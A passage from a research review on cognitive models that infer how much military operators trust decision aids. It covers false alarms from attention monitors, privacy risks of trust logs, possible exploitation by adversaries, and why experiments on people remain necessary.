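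Data were still being collected for the final test, in which the model would trigger the questions, when the paper appeared, so the paper contains no evidence that the questions help anyone calibrate their trust. Related proposals are at a similar stage. Stevens and colleagues built their model of a mock intelligence job to advise software that moves tasks between people. *Toward Adaptive Trust Management for Human-automation Teaming* proposes putting an instance-based model inside a decision aid for train dispatchers, so that the aid could respond to changes in the dispatchers' trust.

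### Wrong guesses and surveillance

Live models will be wrong about officers often enough to matter. Suppose an officer misses 10 of every 100 alerts, and a monitor is right 86% of the time about whether the officer noticed an alert. The monitor would catch about 9 of the missed alerts but would also send about 13 unnecessary reminders. Because more than half of the reminders would be unnecessary, the officer might learn to ignore them all.

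How much this matters depends on what the system does with its guess. Repeating an alert or asking a question takes a few seconds. Klaproth and colleagues also discuss hiding other information to force a pilot's attention onto an alert, which they recognise could reduce the pilot's authority and ability to cope with something unexpected. A pilot who had noticed the alert but was rightly dealing with something more urgent would lose the information needed for that task. For now, the evidence supports only responses that an officer can dismiss at once.

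A system that infers trust also has to monitor the person closely. Most of the aircrew in the cockpit study worked for Airbus, as did two of the researchers, and the team restricted access to the data for privacy reasons. Chaparro Osman and colleagues' system could record when a user left the site and came back. In a military organisation, records like these could reach a promotion board or an inquiry, which might treat the model's estimate that an officer had stopped paying attention as fact. Officers who expected this would have good reason to open articles they did not intend to read, and the model would then learn from behaviour meant to look attentive.

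An enemy could also exploit the records. Lebiere and colleagues' simulations show how someone who can predict an operator's trust could choose the most damaging moment to make an aid fail. A log of when each officer stops checking would make that prediction much easier. Live models should therefore store only the data they need, delete it soon and stay separate from personnel files. A unit could get some of the benefit without monitoring by occasionally asking its officers what they think the aid gets wrong.

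### What still has to come from people

Lebiere and colleagues propose checking a model against existing data, using it to simulate many new conditions, and then testing people in the most interesting ones. Their five kinds of disruption and four displays made 20 conditions, and testing 16 new people in each would have taken 320 participants. Guided by the simulations, an experimenter could begin with one display and put the extra failures in the first, middle or last third.

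People in these experiments will also do things the modeller did not think of. A simulated person in COBALT can choose the aid or the commander, and can follow an arrow or ignore it. In the study of news recommendations, some people rejected extra articles hoping the system would learn from it, and one checked authors on other websites. A model lacks such strategies until somebody sees a person use them and adds them to the model.

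This limitation is serious for language models because an analyst can ask a chatbot to explain itself, challenge its answer or rephrase the question. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly restricted advice to fixed forms, such as a simple cue or a written explanation. Open conversation could improve people's calibration by revealing how competent the adviser is, or worsen it through rhetoric and appeals to authority. A modeller simulating the analyst in the ship incident would have little data on which effect is stronger over repeated conversations.

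Another problem is that a modeller can only assume how much an error matters to an officer. Freel and colleagues' participants lost trust after a severe military error, even though they were only looking at pictures. One wrote that the AI had made a single mistake, "but it was a really big one". Officers in a realistic exercise might react more strongly, or might follow the aid because everyone else did. Exercises cannot reproduce the risk of killing someone, but they can include rank, fatigue and a commander who will ask questions afterwards.

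Finally, the model's predictions depend on assumptions that only data from people can test. Each simulated person in COBALT began with three memories, only one of which was of the aid being right, which is one reason early failures did so much damage. An officer who had used a similar aid for months, or had watched a respected colleague use it, might begin with the equivalent of 40 good memories and hardly react to the same failures. A modeller can simulate both starting points in a few minutes, but finding out which is more realistic requires recording what real officers do in their first weeks with a new aid.
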